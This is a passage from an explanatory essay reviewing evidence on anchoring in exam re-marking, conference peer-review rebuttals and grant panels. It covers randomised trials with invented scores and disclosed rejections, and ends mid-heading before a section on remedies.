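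The calculation also assumes that the examiners' errors are independent, which is wrong if the second examiner misses a point because the first one put no tick beside it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, moving halfway to the first mark reduces the standard deviation only to 2.6. The same problem arises when peer reviewers see their colleagues' scores.

### What may a reviewer change in England?

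In England, reviewers must see the first mark and keep it unless it is wrong. Ofqual's *GCSE 9 to 1 qualification level conditions and requirements* require exam boards to give the reviewer a copy of the student's work with the first examiner's marks and any comments. The reviewer must be trained and can't have marked that answer the first time. A marking error is a mark that an examiner "could not reasonably have" given, for example because of a mistake in adding up, a failure to apply the mark scheme, or an unreasonable academic judgement. Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) explains that the board must correct any error the reviewer finds, even if the mark goes down.

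The first mark stands if it was reasonable, even if the reviewer would have given a different one. Ofqual's *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* explains that two trained examiners can give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake. The exam board OCR (2016) called the process a review of marking rather than a re-mark.

The worked example suggests that this rule makes marks somewhat less accurate. When two reasonable marks differ, a mark between them would usually be closer to the true score than either one. In Ofqual's own experiment, discarding small changes also moved marks further from the true score. Ofqual concluded that a fixed tolerance was a bad idea and left the decision to the reviewer's judgement, but a reviewer who follows the rule still has to ignore small differences of opinion.

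The case for the rule is fairness to students who don't ask for a review. Most requests involve students just below a grade boundary, and in 2014 more than 80 per cent of mark changes were small enough to be ordinary differences between examiners. Suppose two students both deserve 59, both get 59, and the next grade starts at 60. If one school pays for a fresh mark with a standard deviation of 3, its student has about a 43 per cent chance of reaching 60 or more, while the other student stays at 59. Some teachers called reviews a "one way bet" because grades rarely went down.

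The rule only works if reviewers can tell an error from a difference of opinion. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues asked experienced examiners to discuss answers that had received a wide range of marks. They classed 21 of the 64 biology answers as involving a clear misuse of the mark scheme. More often, examiners couldn't be sure what the student meant. In English, the usual problem was that the mark scheme was too vague to settle the disagreement. These answers were unusually hard to mark, but they show that examiners can disagree a lot without anyone having made an error.

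Reviewers seem to keep the first mark more often than they used to. The 2014 reviews of the scripts in Ofqual's experiment changed between 58 and 74 per cent of marks, depending on the paper. Ofqual tightened the rules in 2016, and its *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reports that more than half of that year's reviews left the mark unchanged. According to a commentary in the education magazine Tes, reviews for summer 2025 changed 37.3 per cent of the GCSE marks reviewed and 44.3 per cent of the AS and A level marks. The comparison is rough because the mix of subjects differs. But the sighted reviewers in the 2015 experiment changed at least 69 per cent of marks, so their accuracy may not be a good guide to today's stricter reviews.

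## Do peer reviewers hold to their first score after a rebuttal?

Most peer reviewers keep their first score after a rebuttal, but nobody has shown that anchoring is the reason. The one randomised trial on this question detected no anchoring, though it was too small to rule anchoring out. Unlike the second examiners in the previous section, peer reviewers revise their own scores.

Most of the evidence comes from computer science, where leading conferences matter at least as much as leading journals. Several reviewers score each paper, the authors send a rebuttal, and the reviewers can change their scores. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 conference survey in which 96 per cent of authors wanted the chance to reply, but they also quote a programme chair who called the rebuttal stage "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors".

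### How often do scores change?

According to figures that Liu and colleagues collected, reviewers changed 9.8 per cent of scores at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2016 and 13 per cent at the language-processing conference ACL in 2018.

Newer figures are higher. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, but its website overwrites the first scores. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, therefore saved the scores as soon as the reviews came out. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, analysed 3,006 reviews from EMNLP, another language-processing conference. The figure for TheWebConference comes from a programme chair's blog post, *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* (2025), and counts changes to any of a review's scores.

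| Conference | Reviews with a changed score |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 18.7% |
| ICLR 2025 | 24.5% |
| TheWebConference 2025 | 15% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 29.7% |

There is no usable figure for ICLR 2026. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers during the discussion period, and the organisers began to hear of threats and attempted collusion. They reset every score to its value before the rebuttal.

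The scoring scales explain some of the differences between conferences. EMNLP reviewers could change their scores by half a point, and 24.2 per cent did, while only 5.5 per cent made a larger change. ACL reviewers in 2018 scored in whole numbers from 1 to 6, so anyone who wanted to add half a point had to either add a full point or leave the score unchanged.

Scores at ICLR have also become more likely to change. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that, excluding withdrawn papers, reviewers changed 19 per cent of scores in 2023, 23 per cent in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025. People's susceptibility to anchoring is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years, but reviewers did become more active. In Kargaran and colleagues' data, they joined the discussion with authors for 40 per cent of reviews in 2024 and 51 per cent in 2025.

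### What predicts a change?

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) examines 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018. Reviewers kept 3,377 of their scores, raised 245 and lowered 248. The raised scores went from an average of 2.65 to 3.76, while the lowered ones went from 4.17 to 3.04. The average across all reviews stayed at 3.17. At ICLR 2025, by contrast, reviewers raised almost 17 scores for every one they lowered.

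Gao and colleagues then tried to predict whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. Their measure of success runs up to 1 and weights the three outcomes equally, so always predicting "keep" yields only 0.30. A model that used features of the authors' replies, such as length, politeness and specificity, reached 0.34. A model that used the reviewers' first scores reached 0.53, and adding the reply features raised this to 0.54.

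The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who had scored a paper lower than their colleagues tended to raise their scores, and those who had scored it higher tended to lower them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to pressure to conform. However, a reviewer whose score is far below the others is also more likely to have misunderstood something, which a good rebuttal could correct.

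Rebuttals may also matter more than these figures suggest. For borderline papers, specific and convincing replies made a higher score more likely. Gao and colleagues rated the replies for specificity and persuasiveness using software trained on writing such as news articles and online debates, so it could easily miss what persuades a scientist. Only 31 per cent of authors had agreed to share their replies.

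In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess the scores of about 73,000 initial ICLR reviews from their text, with the scores removed. Reviewers later raised their score 31.9 per cent of the time when the text sounded more favourable than the real score, and 8.3 per cent of the time when it sounded less favourable. Some reviewers had apparently given a score harsher than their own opinion, and were readier to change it.

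In a smaller set of 6,705 reviews, Louis and colleagues gave a model pairs of reviews, one whose score changed and one whose score didn't, and tested how often it could identify which was which. It was right about 75 per cent of the time using the first review alone, and 80 per cent when it also had the exchange between reviewer and authors. The exchange therefore adds some information, but much of the change in scores is predictable before the authors reply.

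### Why unchanged scores don't prove anchoring

Conference scores alone don't show that reviewers anchor on their first scores. A conference has no control scores from reviewers who saw the paper and the rebuttal together from the start, so nobody knows how far the scores should have moved. A reviewer might also keep a score for several reasons other than anchoring.

Some reviews keep their first score without ever receiving a rebuttal. In Kargaran and colleagues' data for 2025, authors had replied to only 66 per cent of the reviews whose scores stayed the same. If we count only reviews that got a reply, the share of scores that changed rises from 24.5 to 32 per cent.

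Reviewers may also keep their first score because they never read the rebuttal, which is neglect rather than anchoring. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers took part in the discussion for only 34.4 per cent of reviews. At ICLR 2025, about 42 per cent of scores changed when the reviewer joined the discussion, compared with 7 per cent when the reviewer didn't. Joining in may not have caused the change, because a reviewer who has decided to raise a score is more likely to write a reply.

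Many rebuttals give reviewers little reason to change their scores. Gao and colleagues rated authors' answers to about 300 criticisms and found that in the weak ones, authors made vague promises, missed the point or apologised, for instance because the deadline had been close. If a reviewer asks for an extra experiment and the authors promise to run it later, the reviewer still has no result to judge.

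A good rebuttal may improve a reviewer's opinion of a paper without changing the score. In 2025, ICLR allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer whose opinion rose considerably, from 6.1 to 6.9, would still find 6 the nearest score. A reviewer may also accept a correction completely but still mark the authors down for having made the mistake.

Reviewers may also be scoring papers relative to one another. *AgentReview* (2024) describes a simulated conference in which language models played the reviewers and authors. Removing the rebuttal stage made little difference to which papers were accepted. The paper suggests anchoring as one explanation, but also that rebuttals may improve all the papers and leave their ranking much the same. A reviewer who is ranking papers would then have no reason to change their scores. The simulation can't show which explanation is true of human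 reviewers.

A changed score is no easier to interpret than an unchanged one. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2025 reviewers who changed their scores in the same pattern as the real ones but learned nothing new about the papers. Each change depended only on the reviewer's own first score and how it compared with the other reviewers' scores. The simulated reviewers agreed more after revising, but the share of chosen papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent. A conference could therefore see many score changes even if none were a sensible response to rebuttals.

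### A trial with a broken figure

Liu and colleagues published their randomised trial in 2024. They recruited 108 computer scientists from nine American research universities, all of whom had published in the previous five years. Seven had finished their PhDs and the rest were PhD students, who also make up a large share of real conference reviewers. Half of the participants went into the experimental group, where the trial worked like this:

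1. An experimenter met the participant on a half-hour video call and said that the study was about how new media, such as animations, affect reviews.
2. The participant read an invented paper on a web page. Its main result was in a figure that should have been animated, but the animation had frozen on its first frame. The frozen figure showed the paper's method improving a rating from 2.21 to just 2.23 on a five-point scale.
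3. The participant gave the paper an Overall score from 1 to 10 and scores from 1 to 4 in five categories, with a sentence to justify each category score. The Evaluation category covered how well the evidence supported the conclusions.
4. The form then asked for comments on the animated figures, or "N/A" from anyone who hadn't seen one. People in this group would normally write "N/A".
5. The experimenter pretended to look over the review while secretly switching the web page to a working version, then acted confused by the "N/A" and asked the participant to reload the page. The animation now played to the end, and the rating rose to 2.63.
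6. The participant reopened the original review and could edit any part of it.

The other 54 participants, the control group, saw the working animation from the start and reviewed the paper once. The paper's text never mentioned the numbers in the figure, so it made sense with either version of the figure.

Each of these odd arrangements removes a different explanation for a revised score that is too low.

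| Possible explanation | How the trial removed it |
|---|---|
| The correction was weak or debatable | The new result was much better, and reading it took no specialist knowledge |
| The correction didn't address the reviewer's criticisms | It changed the paper's main result, which mattered whatever the reviewer had written |
| Reviewers punished the authors for a mistake | The web page seemed to be at fault |
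| The two groups ended up with different information | The reloaded page was identical to the one the control group saw |
| Participants guessed the purpose and tried to look flexible | The cover story hid it, and nobody worked it out |

The broken web page is the cleverest part of the study because nobody could reasonably blame the authors for an animation that failed to load. If they had instead sent the right figure in a rebuttal, a reviewer might have marked them down for carelessness.

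The fault also makes clear how far scores should move. Once reviewers saw the real figure, they should have given the frozen one no weight, as the reviewer who read the wrong grant proposal should have disregarded it. Fully revised scores would therefore match the control scores.

### What the reviewers did

The revised scores came close to the control scores on both measures.

| Average score | Initial | Revised | Control | Share of the gap closed |
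|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 75% |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 108% |

For the Overall score, reviewers moved (5.91 − 5.52) ÷ (6.04 − 5.52), or about 0.75, of the distance they needed to. For Evaluation, they moved slightly further than they needed to, probably by chance. From these averages alone, we might say that reviewers anchored a little on their Overall scores and not at all on Evaluation.

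Liu and colleagues didn't rely on averages for their main tests, because the step from 5 to 6 on a review form may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. They used the Vargha-Delaney A statistic, which needs only the order of the scores. Imagine pairing every control reviewer with every experimental reviewer, which makes 54 × 54 = 2,916 pairs. Then:

A = (pairs where the control score is higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

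An A of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and an A of 1 means that every control reviewer gave a higher score than every experimental reviewer. Liu and colleagues calculated a p-value by shuffling the group labels 100,000 times and counting how often the shuffled labels produced a result at least as large as the observed one.

| Comparison with control scores | A | 95% confidence interval | p |
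|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, initial | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.058 |
| Evaluation, initial | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.0096 |
| Overall, revised | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Evaluation, revised | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.59 | 0.61 |

The comparisons with initial scores test whether the frozen figure made the paper look worse. It clearly did for Evaluation and probably did for Overall. The comparisons with revised scores test for anchoring, and there was no sign of it in Evaluation, Overall or the other four categories.

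### How much anchoring could the trial have missed?

The trial could hardly have detected even total anchoring on the Overall score. If all 54 reviewers had been completely anchored, none would have changed that score, and the test would have given p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence interval, which runs from 0.40 to 0.61, also includes 0.59, the value that total anchoring would have produced.

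The frozen figure lowered the Overall score by 0.52 points, but individual reviewers disagreed by much more than that. Before the trial, Liu and colleagues estimated that about 100 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points. That looks too optimistic. Even with the variation they expected, the true difference would have had to be about 0.6 points for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The scores varied more than expected, which raised the required difference to about 0.7 points, more than the 0.52 observed.

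The result for Evaluation is stronger. If nobody had revised that score, the test would have given p = 0.0096, so the trial would probably have detected total anchoring. But if the reviewers had closed only half the gap, the chance of a significant result would have been at most about one in three. The trial is moderate evidence that reviewers don't simply keep their judgement about a specific result after somebody corrects it. It provides little evidence on whether they move far enough, and almost none on the Overall score, which matters most to authors.

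Liu and colleagues also changed their analysis after preregistering it. They had planned to compare the two groups' average Overall scores. They don't seem to have used the change to choose the result they liked best, since the planned comparison, applied to the published averages and variances, gives a p-value of about 0.33 and wouldn't have found anchoring either. It would have been slightly more sensitive, giving about 0.04 if nobody had revised. The bigger concern is that the more informative test, on Evaluation, wasn't in the plan.

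### How most scores can stay put without anchoring

Of the 54 reviewers in the experimental group, 39 (72 per cent) kept their Overall score after seeing the corrected figure, close to the share at ICLR. Yet the group's scores ended up near those of the control group, so the share of unchanged scores is not enough to show that reviewers were refusing to budge.

A small gap in average scores can close even if most reviewers keep their first scores. The 54 control reviewers gave 326 points in total and the experimental group initially gave 298, so the experimental group needed 28 more points to match. Fifteen reviewers raised their scores, nine by one point and six by two, which added 21. At the same average increase of 1.4 points, 20 reviewers would have closed the gap. The other 34, or 63 per cent of the group, could have kept their first scores, and the group would still have shown no anchoring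 on average.

Of the 39 reviewers who kept their Overall score, 11 had still taken in the correction and changed at least one category score. Across the whole group, 22 reviewers changed their Evaluation score. Those who kept their Overall score may have thought that a better result didn't make up for the paper's other weaknesses. Some participants also said they lacked the background to judge whether even the larger improvement was impressive.

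This doesn't show that each of the 39 was right to keep their first score. Some may have been anchored while others raised their scores too much, and the two errors would partly cancel in the average.

### Would it be the same at a real conference?

The trial used only one paper and one kind of correction, so the result might differ with another paper. It also left out several things that could make a first score harder to change.

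The most obvious difference between the trial and conference reviewing is the audience. Conference reviewers know that other reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee the decisions can see their reviews, and backing down in front of them may be embarrassing. In the trial, only the experimenter was watching, and had just asked the participant to edit the review. That request may have encouraged more revision than a rebuttal would, since reviewers can leave a rebuttal unread.

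Timing may matter too. Participants revised their scores within minutes, while they still remembered their reasons. At ICLR 2025, most reviews came in around 4 November, but reviewers were most active in the discussion about three weeks later. By then a reviewer may remember the score better than the reasons for it. Real reviewers also write much longer justifications than one sentence per category, and the firefighter experiments suggest that explaining a belief can make people more likely to keep it after its evidence is discredited.

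The correction was also unusually easy to accept because it came from a neutral source and nobody could dispute it. A real rebuttal is an argument from people who want a higher score, so reviewers have good reason to discount it. The vaguer the argument, the more easily they can interpret it to fit their first impression.

The trial gives slight evidence that some reviewers are more prone to anchoring than others. Liu and colleagues divided participants by how confident they said they were in their reviews. Among the 41 confident reviewers in each group, the revised and control scores both averaged 6.00. Among the 13 unconfident reviewers in each group, the revised scores averaged 5.62 and the control scores 6.15, so the whole shortfall in the Overall score came from the unconfident reviewers.

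This is the opposite of what we would expect if the most confident people held most firmly to their judgements. Perhaps unconfident reviewers didn't know how much the new result mattered, so they left the score alone. But with 13 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance (A = 0.63, confidence interval 0.42 to 0.83). Liu and colleagues present it as an idea for future work. They found no clear difference between junior and senior participants.

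No replication of the trial seems to have appeared by late 2026. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found 52 experiments on peer review published up to 2025, counting only those run in working journals, conferences and funding agencies, which excludes mock reviews like the trial's. Boudreau concludes that such interventions often change how reviewers behave but have little effect on their core judgements. That fits the general picture that scores are hard to change, but it isn't evidence that reviewers are anchored to their first scores.

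A useful replication would need far more reviewers or a more damaging flaw. With the same paper and the same variation in scores, a trial would need about 420 reviewers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reviewers had closed only half of the Overall gap. If the flaw lowered the initial score by a full point instead of half a point, about 105 in each group would be enough. Recruiting reviewers from a single specialism, as Liu and colleagues suggest, might reduce the number further by making their scores more alike.

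## Do reviewers follow scores and verdicts given by others?

Reviewers often move their scores towards those given by others, though usually only a small part of the way. Hearing that another conference rejected a paper also seems to lower the score they give it. Who speaks first in a discussion makes little or no difference. In the exam studies, an examiner who could see the first mark might have been responding to the comments beside it. Peer review researchers have avoided this problem by showing reviewers invented scores.

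### Scores from colleagues who didn't exist

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment in a real competition for early-stage medical research proposals. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals, with about nine reviews per proposal. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Most then saw their own score beside a made-up range, such as 2–5, presented as the scores of other reviewers. The range always lay entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores, but the awards depended only on the initial ones, so the made-up ranges could not affect who received funding.

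Reviewers changed their score in 47.1 per cent of the 393 reviews where they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and 87 per cent were by one point. The review was anonymous, so reviewers had little reason to worry about looking stubborn or weak.

Including the reviews that didn't change, scores moved by about half a point on average. The invented scores were roughly two or three points away, so this was about a fifth of the distance. That looks like too little by the weighting formula used earlier for the grant proposal. Under that formula, a reviewer who believes that two equally accurate colleagues have independently given a different score should move two-thirds of the way towards their average. Teplitskiy and colleagues also conclude that reviewers gave the other scores too little weight. The experiment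 is therefore at least as good evidence that people hold on to their own scores as that they follow other people's.

The reviewers may have had good reasons for caution. They had read the proposal themselves, and didn't know how carefully the others had read it or why they disagreed. The experiment had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so it can't show how much reviewers should have changed their scores.

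### Who changed their scores?

Telling reviewers that the other scores came from their own discipline or a different one made almost no difference. The reviewers' initial scores and characteristics mattered more.

| Reviewers | How often they changed their score |
|---|---|
| Gave a very high initial score | 64% |
| Gave a middling initial score (3 to 6) | About 49% |
| Gave a very low initial score | 24% |
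| Women | About 13 percentage points more often than men |
| The most highly cited tenth | About 24 percentage points less often than others |

Women and men were about equally confident in their initial scores. Their scores were also about equally close to the average of the other real reviewers, so a difference in accuracy doesn't seem to explain why women revised more. The gap in revision was widest on proposals with mostly male reviewers and disappeared where about 60 per cent were women. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that women in male-dominated fields may assume their unseen colleagues are more competent. Nobody can randomly assign gender or fame, though, so something else about these reviewers may account for the differences.

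Reviewers who revise their scores less have more influence on the final average. Suppose a star and an ordinary reviewer disagree about a proposal, and each moves one point towards the other whenever they revise. If the star revises 24 percentage points less often, the average of their two scores shifts towards the star's by 0.12 points. That is small, but it could decide between two proposals near a funding cut-off.

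### Do low scores pull harder than high ones?

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combines this experiment with a second one, in a competition for research on microbes in the human body. The second competition offered grants of up to $50,000, compared with at most $1,000 in the first. In 334 reviews, reviewers saw an invented range of scores, either 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 on a nine-point scale.

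Across both experiments, compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45 points. Lane and colleagues conclude that negative information influences reviewers more than positive information.

The evidence for this is weaker than those averages suggest. Reviewers who give the top score can only see lower ones, and those who give the bottom score can only see higher ones, so the comparison is partly between enthusiasts and critics. Among reviewers who gave middling scores, and so could see either higher or lower ones, the shifts were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adjusting for the initial score and comparing each reviewer's responses to different proposals widened the gap to 0.91 against 0.51, but with much more uncertainty.

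The invented scores also weren't equally far from the reviewers' own scores in the two directions. Going by the number of reviews at each score in the second experiment, reviewers with middling scores were on average 3.2 points from the centre of the range if they saw a lower one and 2.8 points if they saw a higher one. That could account for some of the remaining difference.

The clearer finding is that reviewers who give a very low score rarely raise it. They may be stubborn, or they may have found a fatal flaw. If they found one, higher scores from reviewers who might have missed it are no reason to disregard it. A reviewer who gave an 8 and then sees several low scores has good reason to look again.

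Either way, the pattern could put risky research at a disadvantage. Suppose a risky proposal gets a 2 and an 8 while a safe one gets two 5s, so both average 5. If the 8 drops by a point 64 per cent of the time and the 2 rises by a point 24 per cent of the time, the risky proposal's expected average falls to 4.8. The safe proposal stays at 5 because its reviewers already agree. But neither experiment measured how risky the proposals were, so this remains a prediction.

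In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85 per cent of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, compared with 74 per cent when they had seen higher scores. Most of the other comments were statements like "I stand by my initial score". One reviewer who had given a 5 saw a range of 1–3, cut the score to 3, and pointed out that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria.

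This looks like the selective search for faults described earlier. An invented score may still have led the reviewer to a real flaw. Or the reviewer may have first decided to lower the score and then looked for a reason.

### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

Reviewers on a committee also hear each other's reasons, and the first person to speak might influence the others. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They chose papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers.

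For 755 of the papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the reviewer with the highest initial score to open the online discussion, and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers mattered because some reviewers never join a discussion. If the researchers had asked only the first reviewer in each case, the two groups of discussions would have differed in who took part as well as in who spoke first. Nobody in the discussions knew about the trial.

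Reviewers didn't always do as asked, but the requests had a large effect on who opened the discussions. The most positive reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. On a scale from 1 to 6, the opener's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

If people follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group than from the second. It accepted 21 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected from herding. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points lower for the first group to 1 point higher.

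The requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44 per cent of papers, so the effect of the opener could be a little more than twice as large as the effect of the request. Even then, letting the keenest reviewer speak first instead of the harshest would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by no more than two or three percentage points. (This assumes that the requests mattered only by swapping those two people.)

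This need not contradict the experiment with invented scores, because the two tested different things. Teplitskiy's team compared reviewers who saw other people's scores with reviewers who didn't. The ICML trial varied only the order in which people spoke in the discussion. Before it began, everyone had written a review and could read all the others, so the first speaker had little new to reveal.

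The ICML reviewers did move towards each other. In both groups the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average score hardly changed. The openers, who were supposed to lead the discussion, also drifted towards everyone else. Those in the first group lowered their scores by 0.10 on average, and those in the second raised theirs by 0.20.

Older laboratory studies found that groups often adopt the first solution proposed. But people who volunteer to go first may be more forceful or better informed. In a 1992 experiment by Suzanne Weisband, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than volunteers. However, everyone knew that the choice was random, so they may have paid less attention to the first speaker.

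The ICML result is strong evidence that a conference needn't worry much about who opens a discussion, provided reviewers have already written down their views and read each other's. It provides little evidence about committees where people hear a colleague's opinion before forming their own.

### Why a panel that agrees can still be wrong

When reviewers agree after a discussion, they may have found the right answer or just settled on a shared one. We can tell which happened, without knowing the right answer, by giving the same applications to several panels. If discussion brings each panel closer to the truth, it should also bring the panels closer to each other.

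Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, studied 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The reviewers sat on four mock panels and shared a pool of 25 real grant applications. Following NIH practice, three members of a panel read each application and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel discussed only the better-scoring half. The three members then announced their final scores, and everyone else scored in private.

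The table shows agreement before and after discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, three assigned reviewers | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Final, three assigned reviewers | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Final, whole panel | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more with each other, but different panels agreed no more than before. Some of the agreement within panels came from the rules, under which members who hadn't been assigned an application were expected to stay within the range of the three announced scores or tell the panel that they had gone outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes these members' scores as anchored to the announced ones.

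One application started with an average of 3.0 in two panels. It finished at 3.0 in one of them. In the other, the three assigned reviewers had each just announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to 5, a worse score. The chair may have been right, but the applicant's result depended on which panel reviewed the application.

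Pier and colleagues go further and conclude that discussion pushed panels apart. For the twelve applications discussed in at least two panels, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after (p = 0.051). But the first figure includes only panels that had liked an application enough to discuss it, which makes the preliminary scores look more alike than they were. One of the twelve had averages of 2.3 and 3.3 in the panels that discussed it, and 5.0 and 4.3 in the two that didn't.

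If we count every panel that scored these twelve applications, the average gap before discussion was also about 1.31 points. This comparison is imperfect too, because adding panels can only widen the gap. Still, the data give no firm reason to think that discussion moved the panels' scores further apart, though it didn't clearly bring them closer together.

Two earlier studies had similar results. In an experiment published in 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. In a study of hospital care published in 2000, Hofer and colleagues found that after discussion, paired reviewers agreed more with each other but not with other pairs.

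Reviewers' initial scores don't always differ this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European research programme, found that expert reviewers' independent scores were already close to each other and to the score they later agreed on, which left little disagreement for discussion to resolve.

### Is a past rejection evidence or an anchor?

Reviewers sometimes know a paper's history before they read it. Some computer science conferences ask authors to declare earlier rejections, and others publish their reviews of rejected papers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how knowing this history affects novice reviewers. They invited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to review one paper each. Those who reviewed well would be invited to review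 for ICML, a real offer that also concealed the study's purpose.

The analysis included 133 reviewers, who reviewed 19 machine-learning papers between them. Each paper had a short checklist on its first page. For a random half of the people invited, the checklist included a statement that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper, whether or not this was true.

Reviewers who saw this gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30, p = 0.036). On separate five-point scales, they scored quality 0.46 points lower and clarity 0.44 points lower. The 0.21-point difference for originality wasn't statistically significant. They were no less confident in their reviews.

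The rejection may have acted as an anchor. The novices may also have deferred to more experienced reviewers, or read the paper looking for the faults that had led to its rejection. Stelmakh and colleagues list these explanations, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

A rejection is also evidence that a paper is weak, because weak papers get rejected more often than strong ones. To judge whether a drop of 0.78 is reasonable, suppose a reviewer should give equal weight to their own reading and to the average quality of papers like this one. If rejected papers are d points worse on average than submissions in general, the reviewer should lower the score by d ÷ 2. A drop of 0.78 would be right if d were about 1.6.

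But a selective conference rejects most of what it receives, so the average rejected paper can't be much worse than the average submission. If the conference accepts one paper in five, then:

d = (average quality of accepted papers − average quality of rejected papers) ÷ 5

For d to be 1.6, accepted papers would have to be about 8 points better than rejected ones on a 1-to-10 scale. That is hardly possible, so on these assumptions the reviewers overreacted. But the trial was small, and the true effect could be as low as 0.24, the bottom of the confidence interval. Accepted papers would then need to be only 2.4 points better, which is quite plausible. The drop was probably too large, but the trial doesn't rule out a sensible response.

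Even a sensible response can be unfair to authors. Conferences often disagree about the same paper, so some good papers get rejected through bad luck. If the next reviewers lower their scores because of the rejection, the same bad luck hurts the authors twice, much as an old grade hurts a student again when it lowers the mark for new work. The authors may also have fixed the original problems, and reviewers who are told only that the paper was rejected don't know what those problems were.

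Experienced reviewers may respond less than students do, but the researchers estimated that about 35 per cent of ICML's reviewers that year were fairly junior.

### How often does the decision change?

An average shift of half a point matters to an applicant only if it changes the decision. Lane and colleagues estimated how often it would from only the reviews where the invented scores happened to match the real reviewers' scores. If the revised scores had been used, four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost their places.

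Those figures are probably too high for a typical competition. The estimate used 160 reviews of 72 proposals, about two each, so one changed score could move a proposal far up or down the ranking. The full competitions had about nine and seven reviews per proposal, so each change would have had less effect.

Real panels appear to change fewer decisions, but the figures are not directly comparable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which discussion moved 10 to 13 per cent of all proposals across the funding line, while the 40 per cent above is a percentage of winners. Suppose a funder supports 20 proposals out of 100. If 10 cross the line, five move up and five move down, so a quarter of the original winners lose their grants.

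Boudreau's review found that experimental changes to peer review often leave reviewers' core judgements much as they were. According to the review, verdicts do tend to change depending on who does the reviewing and which information is brought to reviewers' attention. The experiments here mostly fit that pattern. Changing the order of speakers at ICML had no detectable effect on decisions, while showing people a score or a past rejection did change their scores.

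Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. If so, other people's scores should matter most among good proposals of similar quality, where a small change in score can reverse the order. Revised scores would have changed some of the winners, but nobody knows whether the new winners would have been better, because neither the experiments in the review nor Lane's measured the true quality of the work.

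## What reduces anchoring in evaluation, and at what cost?

Asking people why an anchor might be wrong reduced anchoring by a third to two-thirds in the main experiments. Warning them about the bias, or paying them to be accurate, does little or nothing. These remedies try to change how an evaluator thinks. Another approach changes what the evaluator sees and when, for instance by hiding a colleague's mark until the evaluator has given their own. This can keep an anchor out of the evaluator's mind altogether, but it usually takes more time or staff, and researchers have tested it less directly.

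### Considering the opposite

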